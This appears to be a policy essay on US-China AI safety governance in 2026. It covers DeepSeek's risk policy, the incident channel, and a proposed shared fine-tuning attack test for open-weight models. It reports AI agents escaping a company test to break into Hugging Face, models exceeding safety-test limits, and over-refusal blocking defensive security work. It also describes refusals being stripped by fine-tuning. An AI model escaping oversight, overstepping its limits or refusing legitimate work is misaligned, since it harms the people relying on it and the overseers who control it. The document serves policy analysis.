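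OpenAI's second comparison used the same logic as DeepSeek's tiers. Strong Chinese open-weight models were already available, which made it easier for an American company to justify releasing its own. If developers in each country treat the other country's latest releases as the baseline, the level of danger they accept can rise without either government changing a rule.

A DeepSeek model with weak hacking skills would pass through L1 on its original abilities. If fine-tuning could easily improve those skills, OpenAI's method might detect this, but a test without filters would not. OpenAI's method is the most useful part of American practice for DeepSeek to copy, and copying it would not require agreement on which political answers are acceptable.

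### Hugging Face's turn to a Chinese model

Strict refusals can hinder legitimate security work, as Hugging Face found when it investigated its break-in in the summer of 2026. Commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code. A victim and an attacker may submit the same code, so cautious filters treated Hugging Face's request like a criminal's. Its staff turned instead to GLM-5.2, which they could run without an American company's filters.

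After the company blocked the request, the user did the work on another model, where the company's filters and account monitoring no longer applied. A company that sees only its own service might count that block as a success. The switch did no harm here because the user was defending itself, but an attacker can do the same. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused in ten exploit-building tasks, so the strict American filters would have delayed an attacker only as long as it took to obtain the other model.

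One case doesn't show how many users would switch. Hugging Face runs the main site for sharing open-weight models, and its staff know how to use them. A hospital attacked by criminals might have no one who could set up a model that large, so over-refusal may harm it more than it harmed Hugging Face.

The case shows that a standard for hacking should measure how often a model refuses legitimate defensive work. China's national standard already tests for over-refusal, but on subjects such as politics, history and health. The American rules set no limit on over-refusal. The case does not show that the American companies should have dropped their filters, since they could let identified security staff use a less restricted model. Z.ai said it would do something similar by reserving the most sensitive hacking functions of GLM-5.3 for verified users of its service.

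### What companies disclose

It would be a large change if DeepSeek kept its promise to publish its test results. SemiAnalysis found that only about 1% of Chinese releases had published safety results by launch. The count gives small specialised models the same weight as flagships, so the figure for the most capable models could be higher. Without the same count for American companies, it also can't show how large the gap between the countries is.

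Some Chinese developers probably test their models for serious risks without publishing the results. In September 2025, Digitimes cited a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its models for extreme risks. Experts told Digitimes that Chinese companies kept such results private because officials were wary of AI's dangers and the companies did not want to damage confidence in the market. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a nonprofit in Singapore, said American companies published theirs partly to help raise money.

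If that explanation is right, a low publication rate reflects what companies gain from disclosure more than how much testing they do. It would also make DeepSeek's decision to commission a public assessment more significant. *DeepSeek無護欄 4成改寫關機腳本* (范, 2026) reports that most companies that had previously paid for outside safety audits were American.

### Rules, business and imitation

China's binding rules explain little of DeepSeek's policy. The company helped write the national standard, which lists 31 risks, but the policy's four areas don't include forbidden political speech, and three of them (hacking, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control) aren't named among the 31. DeepSeek's chatbot must still meet the standard, so the new policy adds to what the standard requires.

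One detail, DeepSeek's minimum of seven members for its committee, does seem to come from a Chinese rule. China's trial measures on ethics reviews in science and technology, in force since December 2023, set the same minimum for review committees.

National guidance may have had a broader influence. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns of automated cyberattacks and of AI systems that improve themselves. The framework is voluntary, but in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (陈, 2026), law professor Wen Yuheng says regulators can use it as a yardstick and companies that follow it can win customers' trust. Officials were also considering limits on open weights, so DeepSeek had reason to show that it could regulate itself before they acted.

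DeepSeek's policy most closely matches the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The code names the same four areas, except that it adds radiological and nuclear weapons to the chemical and biological ones. It also uses the term "systemic risk", asks developers to consider what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, and requires safety margins. DeepSeek's models are available in Europe, so the company has a commercial reason to prepare documents that EU officials would recognise. The resemblance suggests that European rules shaped the policy more than American ones did, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek copied the code, because the Shanghai framework includes much of the same material.

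In the United States, companies wrote their frameworks before legislators required them. Anthropic's first policy came two years before California's law, which requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The companies therefore can't have chosen which harms to cover in response to that law, although the law may now discourage them from dropping a commitment. No American rule required the filters that blocked Hugging Face. The companies more likely added them because they feared being blamed for a cyberattack.

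Each policy also suits its company's business. Anthropic and Google earn money from access to closed models and have strict rules about protecting weights. DeepSeek depends on open releases for much of its influence, and its policy lets it continue them as long as its models stay behind the strongest ones. The safety concerns may still be sincere, but this fit makes the policies weak evidence of what a company would give up for safety.

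It is harder to judge whether DeepSeek imitated American developers. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) places the policy alongside OpenAI's statement in November that it had paused some internal training to meet safety standards, and Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model from November to January. DeepSeek probably could not have set up a committee and drafted its policy in response to those announcements within two weeks. But it had three years of American frameworks to learn from, and they all share the basic method of testing for a few extreme risks and tying protections to the results.

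DeepSeek's policy also complicates the theory's prediction that companies behind their rivals will weaken safeguards, because DeepSeek announced stricter ones while it was behind. But if V4 Pro 0813 is typical, most of its current models would be L1, so the strictest conditions may not yet have constrained it. 刘 doubts whether AI companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. DeepSeek will first face that choice when it has a model that leads in one of the four areas, and no official has told it to keep the weights private.

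## What the two governments have agreed so far

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. They have not agreed on which uses developers must prevent, how to test a model, or which safeguards it needs before release. Some companies and scientists have agreed on more than the governments have.

### Promises before 2026

In November 2023, both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at an AI summit in Britain. Its 28 signatory countries singled out risks in "cybersecurity and biotechnology", but the declaration doesn't oblige anyone to prevent them. At later summits, China did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul in May 2024, and the US refused to sign the statement in Paris in February 2025.

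In Seoul, sixteen companies, including one from China, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), made more specific promises by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. This commits them to protection before release, but each company chooses which harms to cover, which tests to run and where to set its thresholds. The frameworks were due by February 2025, but the Future of Life Institute found none from Z.ai later that year. In 2026, Z.ai helped write a safety framework for open-weight models.

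Chinese and Western scientists have come closest to a shared list of harms. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed on five red lines. They said no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers about its ability to do any of these things. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control also appear in California's law and the Shanghai framework. Scientists can agree on such a list more easily than governments because they don't have to enforce it.

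### The May summit and the APEC statement

When Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the misuse of open models by non-state actors was reportedly on the agenda. This would have addressed the main gap in both countries' rules, which is that neither requires safeguards to survive fine-tuning. The leaders also discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). What the two governments agreed about AI in September does not mention open models.

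On July 23, ministers from the 21 members of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), including the US and China, met in Chengdu and issued a statement backing open-source AI with "strong security assurance". They also called for respect for "security, data protection and intellectual property rights", as quoted in The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026).

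The phrase "strong security assurance" doesn't specify a harm, a test or a safeguard. It may be easy to sign because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A Chinese official could take the phrase to include control of political content, while an American could take it to mean that a model contains no hidden malware. Similarly, American officials might read "intellectual property rights" as ruling out distillation, which Chinese companies deny using improperly.

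Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, thinks the wording lets hesitant governments accept open models while still testing and verifying them. Some governments may use it that way, but it would not help them decide whether a particular model passes. For example, they could not use it to judge Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published four days after the statement.

### The September dialogue

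Several accidents over the summer made the talks more urgent. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot broke into other organisations' systems or went beyond the limits of a safety test.

On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, China's vice-premier for economic policy, in New York. Bessent told reporters that the US had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials from the two countries had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but held no second round.

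Putting AI under the trade talks has a clear advantage because trade officials meet regularly, and this was their eighth round. However, a quarrel over tariffs could now hold up the AI talks too, and the trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. Another drawback is that Bessent and He are economic officials, while a shared standard would have to reconcile tests written by the NSA, CAISI and TC260.

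Four days later, with Xi in Washington, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi, however, said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that Trump was publicly rejecting new guardrails while his Treasury secretary was privately proposing a formal channel.

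### Two texts of one agreement

The White House published its account of the summit late on September 25, and the Chinese government published its own on September 26. The table compares their passages on AI, using the American wording quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) and the Chinese wording from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

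| Item | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

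The texts are almost identical apart from the name of the technology. The White House says both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text keeps "AI". This makes no practical difference as long as American officials use their term for all AI. If they later took it literally, a cyberattack using an ordinary open-weight model might count as an incident under the Chinese text but not the American one.

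Neither passage defines "incident". Berkowitz (2026) adds, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that it is unclear what each government would have to tell the other.

The AI agreement doesn't name a particular harm, but the Chinese document is more specific about other subjects. It gives a figure of $30 billion for reciprocal tariff cuts, and it attributes dozens of arrests in the two countries to joint police work on new synthetic drugs and the chemicals used to make them. So the two governments can work together against a particular harm when both have already outlawed it.

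### What the channel could do

The channel would probably be most useful when one government might mistake an accident for an attack. If OpenAI agents broke into a Chinese power company's network, as about 700 of them did at Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might suspect the American military. An American official could explain through the channel that the agents had escaped from a company's test, and OpenAI could shut them down. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that agreed contacts and procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.

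The channel would help less with an open-weight model. If a criminal modified a Chinese model so that it no longer refused harmful requests, then used it to attack American hospitals, the US could ask Beijing for help. The developer might explain how the model behaves or help trace the attacker. But nobody could recall the criminal's copy, and the agreement doesn't require developers to build any safeguards into the weights before release.

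The two governments also have to find out about an incident before they can report it. California normally gives developers 15 days to report one, and developers may never hear of incidents involving downloaded copies of their models. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the channel could build confidence between the two governments, but says the question is whether they will use it effectively. Lim and Kok note that companies have no role in it.

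Earlier direct lines between the two countries have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements on the AI channel leave out who would staff it and what would happen after an alert.

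### Shenzhen and the November round

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to go further by sharing "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be the first step towards a shared test. But this was one government's expectation, and comparing methods would not commit either side to adopting the other's.

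Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during the APEC summit. Xi said the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). At the summit, Trump opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

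Trump gave NBC a more encouraging account, saying that he and Xi both favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua's report of the meeting doesn't mention guardrails, so Trump's remark is weak evidence of an agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says* that APEC's members also reached a consensus on AI that month, but that the Chinese official who announced it gave no details.

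As of December 5, 2026, no public record shows that the AI dialogue due in November took place or produced anything. Officials may have met privately, or the two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the dialogue. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### How far each text goes

The table shows which parts of a harmful-use standard each text or statement touches.

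| Text or statement | Who made it | List of harms | Test | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Names areas of risk | Encourages testing in general | None required |
| Beijing red lines, 2024 | Scientists | Five red lines | No shared test | None specified |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies | Each company decides | Each company decides | Withhold a model whose risks stay too high |
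| APEC statement, July 2026 | 21 economies | None in the phrase on open source | None in the phrase | "Strong security assurance", undefined |
| Agreement on a dialogue and channel, September 2026 | US and China | None | None | None before release, only notice of incidents |
| Bessent's speech, November 2026 | US | None | An expected exchange of methods | None |
| Leaders' remarks in Shenzhen, November 2026 | Each leader separately | Xi mentions loss of control | None | Trump mentions "minimum guardrails", undefined |

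The US and Chinese governments have agreed to general discussion and to warnings about incidents, but only companies have firmly promised to hold back a dangerous model. A developer in either country could comply with the governments' agreement without changing any of its safeguards.

### Chips and copying

American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China are the longest-running dispute. US officials and some American companies see them as a way to preserve a lead that matters for national security. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the US and the world. He called for slowing AI development for safety reasons, which he said would require cooperation with China, but he also wanted to keep the chip restrictions.

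Chinese officials saw the essay as evidence that Americans use safety to hold China back. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry accused its critics of "fearmongering" and that the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Combining a slowdown with chip controls would mean that China limited its developers while the US kept its hardware advantage. An American who believed China would use a lead for military purposes would want that combination. The two positions are hard to reconcile because each follows from a different view of what the other country would do with the lead.

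The US government tightened the chip restrictions again on November 16, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. China had published a proposal to restrict exports of AI technology a month earlier, which gives American officials similar grounds for complaint.

The dispute over copying affects testing more directly. In September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. China called the accusation "groundless" and has accused the US of trying to build a monopoly in AI.

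A shared test would require laboratories to exchange questions, methods and perhaps access to models. An American company might fear that Chinese testers would use its model's answers as training data. A Chinese company might fear that American testers would publicise every weakness they found as a reason to ban its models, as some American politicians did with CAISI's results for DeepSeek.

### Suspicion of safety rules

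Each government also suspects the other of making proposals to help its own industry. At the UN Security Council in September, Pakistan's representative warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Beijing probably shares this concern, since Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries. Rules designed for closed models and expensive testing would suit the largest American companies and could exclude Chinese developers that depend on open releases.

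American officials have the opposite worry. Trump argues that regulation could let China overtake the US, and Xi is calling for shared rules and technical standards while China is trying to catch up. China's new organisation includes no major Western democracy. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said after the September agreement that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He could see a binding standard agreed with Beijing as the start of that drift, even if it covered only pathogens.

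These suspicions can affect the talks even if they are wrong. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that he thinks the two sides will start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to build trust. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press before the September summit that a formal AI agreement might be nearly impossible. She thought it would be enough for the leaders to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries, which would give their officials political room to cooperate.

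A warning channel requires less trust than a shared safeguard. A government can choose what its warnings reveal and ignore false ones it receives. But a government that accepts limits on its own developers has to trust that the other country's developers are observing the same limits. Compliance is partly easier to check for open-weight models, because each country can test the other's releases.

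## Proposals for a shared technical standard, and the objections

In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed on an incident channel for use after something has gone wrong. In a November article for Caixin, Abiri argues that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Researchers have suggested several ways to set such requirements for open-weight models without first agreeing on which answers to political questions are acceptable.

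### Three proposals

Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper suggest starting with open-weight models. Their main reason, given in a June 2026 article for The Wire China, is that anyone can inspect them. American and Chinese laboratories can download each other's models and check them against a standard without having to trust the developers' reports.

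Loke and Casper also think the two governments have similar interests. Both want open models to thrive, and a disaster involving an open model could turn the public in both countries against them. Rules in one country would not be enough, because the models cross borders easily. China blocks Hugging Face, for example, yet 41% of the models people download from it come from Chinese companies.

Proponents would begin with a working group of technical and policy experts from both countries, advised by leading developers. If that succeeded, the two sides could write shared standards for high-risk open-weight models and later discuss red lines for closed ones.

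However, outsiders can freely inspect a model only after its developer has published the weights, and by then nobody can recall them. Inspection could expose a breach and discourage later ones, but to prevent the first breach, a tester trusted by the other country would have to check the model before release.

Özcan and colleagues propose graded release, in which a developer releases a model only as openly as the developer can show is safe. Most models could remain open to everyone. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, much as the UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to its medical data. Other researchers could run experiments in a *sandbox*, a closed environment where they can't obtain the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these arrangements.

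Government AI institutes would develop the thresholds and tests, because formal international certification is slow. They could also work with intelligence agencies and turn classified findings into guidance for other countries. The Chinese government endorsed a loosely similar principle when its 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan called for tiered safety governance, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). But if the two countries chose different thresholds, a developer in one could publish a model as dangerous as one restricted in the other.

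*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks to each side of working together. Joint research might make AI more capable in general, help the rival more than it helps them, reveal national secrets, or give the rival a chance to plant a backdoor.

| Kind of work | Example | Main danger | How hard is it to share? |
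|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving that a reported test result is accurate | Inspectors learn about the other side's hardware or security | Less hard |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Countries write rules that favour their own companies | Less hard |
| Infrastructure | Sharing computers for safety research | Someone uses them to build a harmful system | Harder |
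| Evaluations | Testing models for weapons knowledge together | Questions and methods reveal secrets or improve the rival's models | Harder |

Evaluations are hard to share because testers try to get a model's best possible performance, and the techniques they use can improve a rival's products. Telling a model to "think step by step" is one such technique, and some developers now include it in their models' standing instructions. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress.

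Bucknall and colleagues therefore suggest cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. That would reveal few secrets, but it is a poor starting point for the US and China because their governments disagree about which political answers are false or biased. They would more easily agree that a model should not help make a pathogen, although sharing the questions used to test whether it does would be harder.

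Other experts favour modest first steps. At a Brookings Institution event in October 2026, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now and suggested discussing standards and guidelines instead. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate arms control (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) recommends bringing more technical experts into unofficial talks and giving America's national laboratories a role.

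### Four levels of agreement

The US and Chinese governments could agree on one or more of four things, which are a list of harms, a test, a safeguard, and recognition of each other's test results.

| Agreement | What the two sides must share | What each can keep secret | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of harms | Definitions of a few harms | Its tests, safeguards and intelligence | The other country's published rules omit a harm |
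| Common test | The attack budget, scoring method and pass mark | Its questions and strongest attacks | A released model fails when the other side repeats the test |
| Common protection | A description of the method | Training data and code | A released model knows what the method should have removed |
| Mutual recognition | Test reports and rules for approving laboratories | Its questions | Spot checks contradict the reports |

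A list of harmful uses would be the easiest to agree on. Official texts in both countries already mention biological and chemical weapons, although China's guidance is voluntary and the binding American rules come from individual states. But without a test of whether safeguards work, a government could list pathogens and still accept almost any safeguard.

A common test could be modelled on the Open Skies Treaty, whose members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory using certified sensors with an agreed resolution. Bucknall and colleagues note that the country being observed can inspect the aircraft first, so it knows how much the other side will be able to see. Similarly, the US and China could agree on a fixed attack for testing safeguards and keep their better methods private. The agreed attack might miss dangers that a stronger one would find, so a pass would not prove that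 a model was safe.

Rivals have shared safeguards before, as when the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs in the early 1960s for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries benefited from avoiding an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

Data filtering is harder to share safely, because a would-be attacker could use a detailed list of the papers to remove as a reading list. Inspectors could not easily confirm from the weights that a developer had used the filter, but they could test the model's knowledge. A standard that required a result and let developers choose the method would be simpler, and would let them adopt better methods later.

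Mutual recognition requires the fewest changes to national rules but a good deal of trust, since a government might approve its own companies' models too readily. Spot checks would help detect this. Suppose a country reports that 20 released models passed, but five of those reports are false, and the other country retests four models at random. If a retest always exposes a false report, the chance of catching at least one is about 72%. With ten retests, it rises to 98%.

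Even companies in the same country have struggled to arrange tests of each other's models. Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models earlier in 2026, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

### An illustrative clause

A common test for biology might include a clause like this one:

> A developer may publish a model's weights only after an approved laboratory has fine-tuned copies of the model on up to 160,000 examples of sensitive biology, using up to 40 combinations of settings. The most dangerous copy may score no more than 5 percentage points above the harmless baseline on a biology hazard test of 2,000 questions.

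The size of the attack comes from the *Deep Ignorance* experiments and the number of settings from TamperBench. The other numbers are invented.

Suppose the baseline is 34%, so the limit is 39%. One developer filters its training data, and its model scores 34% before the attack and 38% after it, so the developer can publish the weights. Another developer relies on refusal training. Its model refuses almost every question at first but scores 60% after the laboratory fine-tunes it. That developer can't publish the weights, because refusals that an attacker can remove don't count under the clause.

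Both sides would first have to define a *harmless baseline*. If it were the score from random guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options per question, a five-point margin would set the limit at 30%. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models, which scored about 34% before any attack, would fail. If the baseline were instead those models' score, the limit would be about 39%, and the unfiltered model, at 43.2%, would still fail without any attack. The choice of baseline could therefore matter more than the size of the margin.

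A baseline from a small filtered model might also be too low to judge a much more capable model fairly, so the two sides could use filtered models of several sizes to estimate how the baseline should rise with general ability.

Using more questions reduces the effect of chance on the score. For a model that gets 39% right, the margin of error is about 4 points with 500 questions and 2 points with 2,000. With only 500, two honest laboratories could easily disagree about a model near the limit. The laboratory should also use a separate set of questions to choose the most dangerous copy, because otherwise one of the 40 copies might fail by chance.

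Someone also has to hold the test questions. If both governments held the same questions, either could leak them to a developer, which could then train a model to do badly on them. The questions might also reveal which biological threats each government worries about most.

Each country could instead write its own bank of test questions and keep it secret. Both could then test the same public models, such as gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4. If the models averaged 40% on the Chinese questions and 50% on the American ones, the two sides would know that the Chinese bank was harder and could adjust the Chinese pass mark without seeing each other's questions. However, two banks could be equally hard on average even if one left out an important danger.

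The developer's own country could test the model before release, and the other country could repeat the test afterwards. A Chinese company would then not have to give unreleased weights to an American laboratory, but the second test would come too late to stop a dangerous release. A sealed computer system that took in one side's weights and the other side's questions, and gave out only a score, might allow both tests before release. Both sides would still have to trust the hardware. Bucknall and colleagues report early demonstrations of test environments that keep the questions private.

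A third party could hold the questions. For chemical weapons, Özcan and colleagues point to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose scientific advisers regularly assess new technology. There is no obvious candidate for biology, since the Biological Weapons Convention has only a small support unit.

The two sides would also have to choose the fine-tuning examples, which could help someone teach a model dangerous biology, and decide whether the laboratory could supply scientific papers in the prompt. The clause excludes supplying papers because no *Deep Ignorance* model withstood that attack when it was combined with fine-tuning. A model could pass and still help someone who had the right papers.

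### Making censorship harder to remove

A method that keeps people from removing a model's refusal to discuss weapons could also keep them from removing political censorship, because nothing limits the method to harms that both governments recognise. Tamirisa and colleagues used the same basic method to restrict weapons knowledge and to protect refusals more generally.

Durable censorship could prevent the kind of retraining that the American company Perplexity did on DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025. Perplexity's staff identified about 300 topics that the model censored and prepared 40,000 prompts in several languages, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. They then trained the model to answer questions it had previously avoided.

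Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page describing the new model, reports a test with more than 1,000 examples, in which human reviewers and AI graders checked whether the model evaded questions or gave sanitised answers. Perplexity says the model is uncensored and matched the original on reasoning tests. These are the company's own results, but they fit wider evidence that fine-tuning can change what a model refuses without much harm to its abilities.

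DeepSeek probably added much of R1's censorship late in training. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, which had contributed to R1's training. V3 censored only about 13% of them. The comparison exaggerates the difference because it used only prompts that R1 censored, but it shows that V3 lacked most of R1's censorship.

If DeepSeek could have made those refusals permanent, Perplexity might have had to accept them or use another model. According to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), political control changes in some ways but not others when developers build it into a model. One important difference is reach. A national website filter affects people using the internet in that country, whereas R1's refusals came with every downloaded copy.

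A joint research programme could make methods for protecting refusals better and cheaper, even though a government can fund them without an international agreement. The US and China could avoid improving these methods by sharing a test of dangerous knowledge instead. The illustrative clause would not have stopped Perplexity from removing refusals, because it limits what an altered model knows about biology and doesn't require the model to keep any refusals.

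This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because a government could adapt the same test to forbidden history, and developers could filter accounts of a massacre out of the training data. People could restore a model's knowledge of a well-documented event with a few articles, but restoring specialist biology may take much more material and expertise. A short list of harms that neither side could extend alone would also keep the agreement from becoming a general licence for censorship.

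### Demanding what no method delivers

A strict standard could amount to a ban on open weights, since no method has yet kept refusals in place under a strong attack. Data filtering has worked better in biology, but only in small models.

Özcan and colleagues accept that some models should stay closed, writing that if a model "cannot be released safely, it must not be released at all". They also hope that better methods will allow more open releases, and mention research on encrypting weights so that only someone with a key can modify the model. Such encryption might reduce misuse, but it would also remove much of the freedom that makes open weights useful.

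The two governments could introduce the test in stages. For the first two years, for example, laboratories could publish the results without blocking any release. This would show how current models perform and whether the two countries' laboratories get similar scores. The governments could then set a binding limit for models above a certain level of ability. However, developers could release dangerous models during the trial, so the governments might need an emergency limit for extreme results from the start.

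Developers have no reliable model-level safeguard against hacking, so a reporting rule may be the only realistic option there for now. Biology is a better subject for a first binding test.

### Open research and closed companies

Tests could also cost more than universities and small companies can afford. In *Deep Ignorance*, the largest attack took about 34 chip-hours on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. If computing time rose in proportion to model size, one attack on Kimi K3 would take about 14,000 chip-hours, and 40 attacks would take more than half a million. The actual time could be much lower if the model used only some of its weights for each word. The tests would still be a large burden for developers in China, where computing power is scarce.

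Governments could reduce the burden by paying for the tests and exempting models too weak to give meaningful help with a weapon. Officials would have to check exemptions by measuring a model's ability rather than its size, since a small model could still specialise in biology. Laboratories could also try all 40 settings on a smaller version of a model and use only the most effective few on the full one.

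In July 2026, 32 technology companies and industry groups warned US policymakers against premature restrictions on open weights. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they argued that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure and weaken competition, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). The signatories included Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open-weight models, and Meta, which publishes some of its own.

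Their best argument is that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability to find and fix weaknesses. This applies strongly to hacking, as Hugging Face's experience showed. It applies less to making pathogens, because far fewer people need unrestricted help with that and institutions could give vetted scientists access.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. That could happen if American limits drove users to less careful developers abroad. A rule that applied equally in the US and China would reduce this problem, although developers elsewhere could still ignore it.

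A shared standard could even help open developers if passing its biology test gave them some legal protection. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbor for open weights. Safe harbors generally protect companies from certain legal claims if they meet set conditions, and passing the biology test could be one of those conditions.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the US make developing safer open-weight models a national priority. The US could do this without waiting for China to agree, and it would give hospitals and businesses a better choice. It would do less to stop attackers, who could keep using whichever capable model had the weakest safeguards.

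### Safety tests as trade weapons

Loke and Casper warn that governments may be tempted to use safety standards against each other's companies. American officials could set a limit that current Chinese models don't meet and use the results to exclude them, and Chinese officials could do the same to American models. Companies would then have a reason to oppose the test even if they supported its purpose.

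Many in China already see American AI policy as one of containment and restriction, as Su (2026) describes it in *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, a Global Times opinion article. American companies have their own complaints. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese actors can use world trade rules favouring international standards to justify imposing standards that Chinese companies promoted and benefit from. They add that such misuse is the exception and that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

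The two sides could make the test harder to abuse by applying the same limit to their own models and publishing the results together. They could start with one American and one Chinese model already on the market, so that neither government could use the first failure as evidence against only the other. They could also give a developer time to repeat a disputed test before officials acted on it. These steps would not stop a government from banning a foreign model for another reason, such as fears about spying.

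### Models already released

People would keep their copies of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and other powerful open-weight models whatever the two governments agreed. If one of those models could already give expert help with a pathogen, restricting a weaker new model would achieve little. Laboratories should therefore test the strongest of these models before setting the limit.

If an existing model scores 55% on the biology test after fine-tuning, while the limit for new models is 39%, the developer of a new model that scores 50% could reasonably complain that it adds little danger. But if the governments raised the limit to 55%, they would accept the existing danger as normal, and each exception could make the next one easier to justify.

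A fixed limit makes more sense if future models are likely to be much more dangerous than existing ones. As older models become less attractive for ordinary work, fewer people may maintain and improve them. But attackers can still keep copies and apply new training methods to them, so a release rule cannot replace other defences, such as better monitoring of laboratories and disease outbreaks.

### A precedent in cryptography

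Bucknall and colleagues cite international cryptography standards as an example of countries agreeing on a security framework while keeping their own secure systems. One of these standards, ISO/IEC 19790, sets requirements for *cryptographic modules*, the chips or software that encrypt data and protect the keys. The American standard adopts these requirements, and a Chinese national standard follows the same approach.

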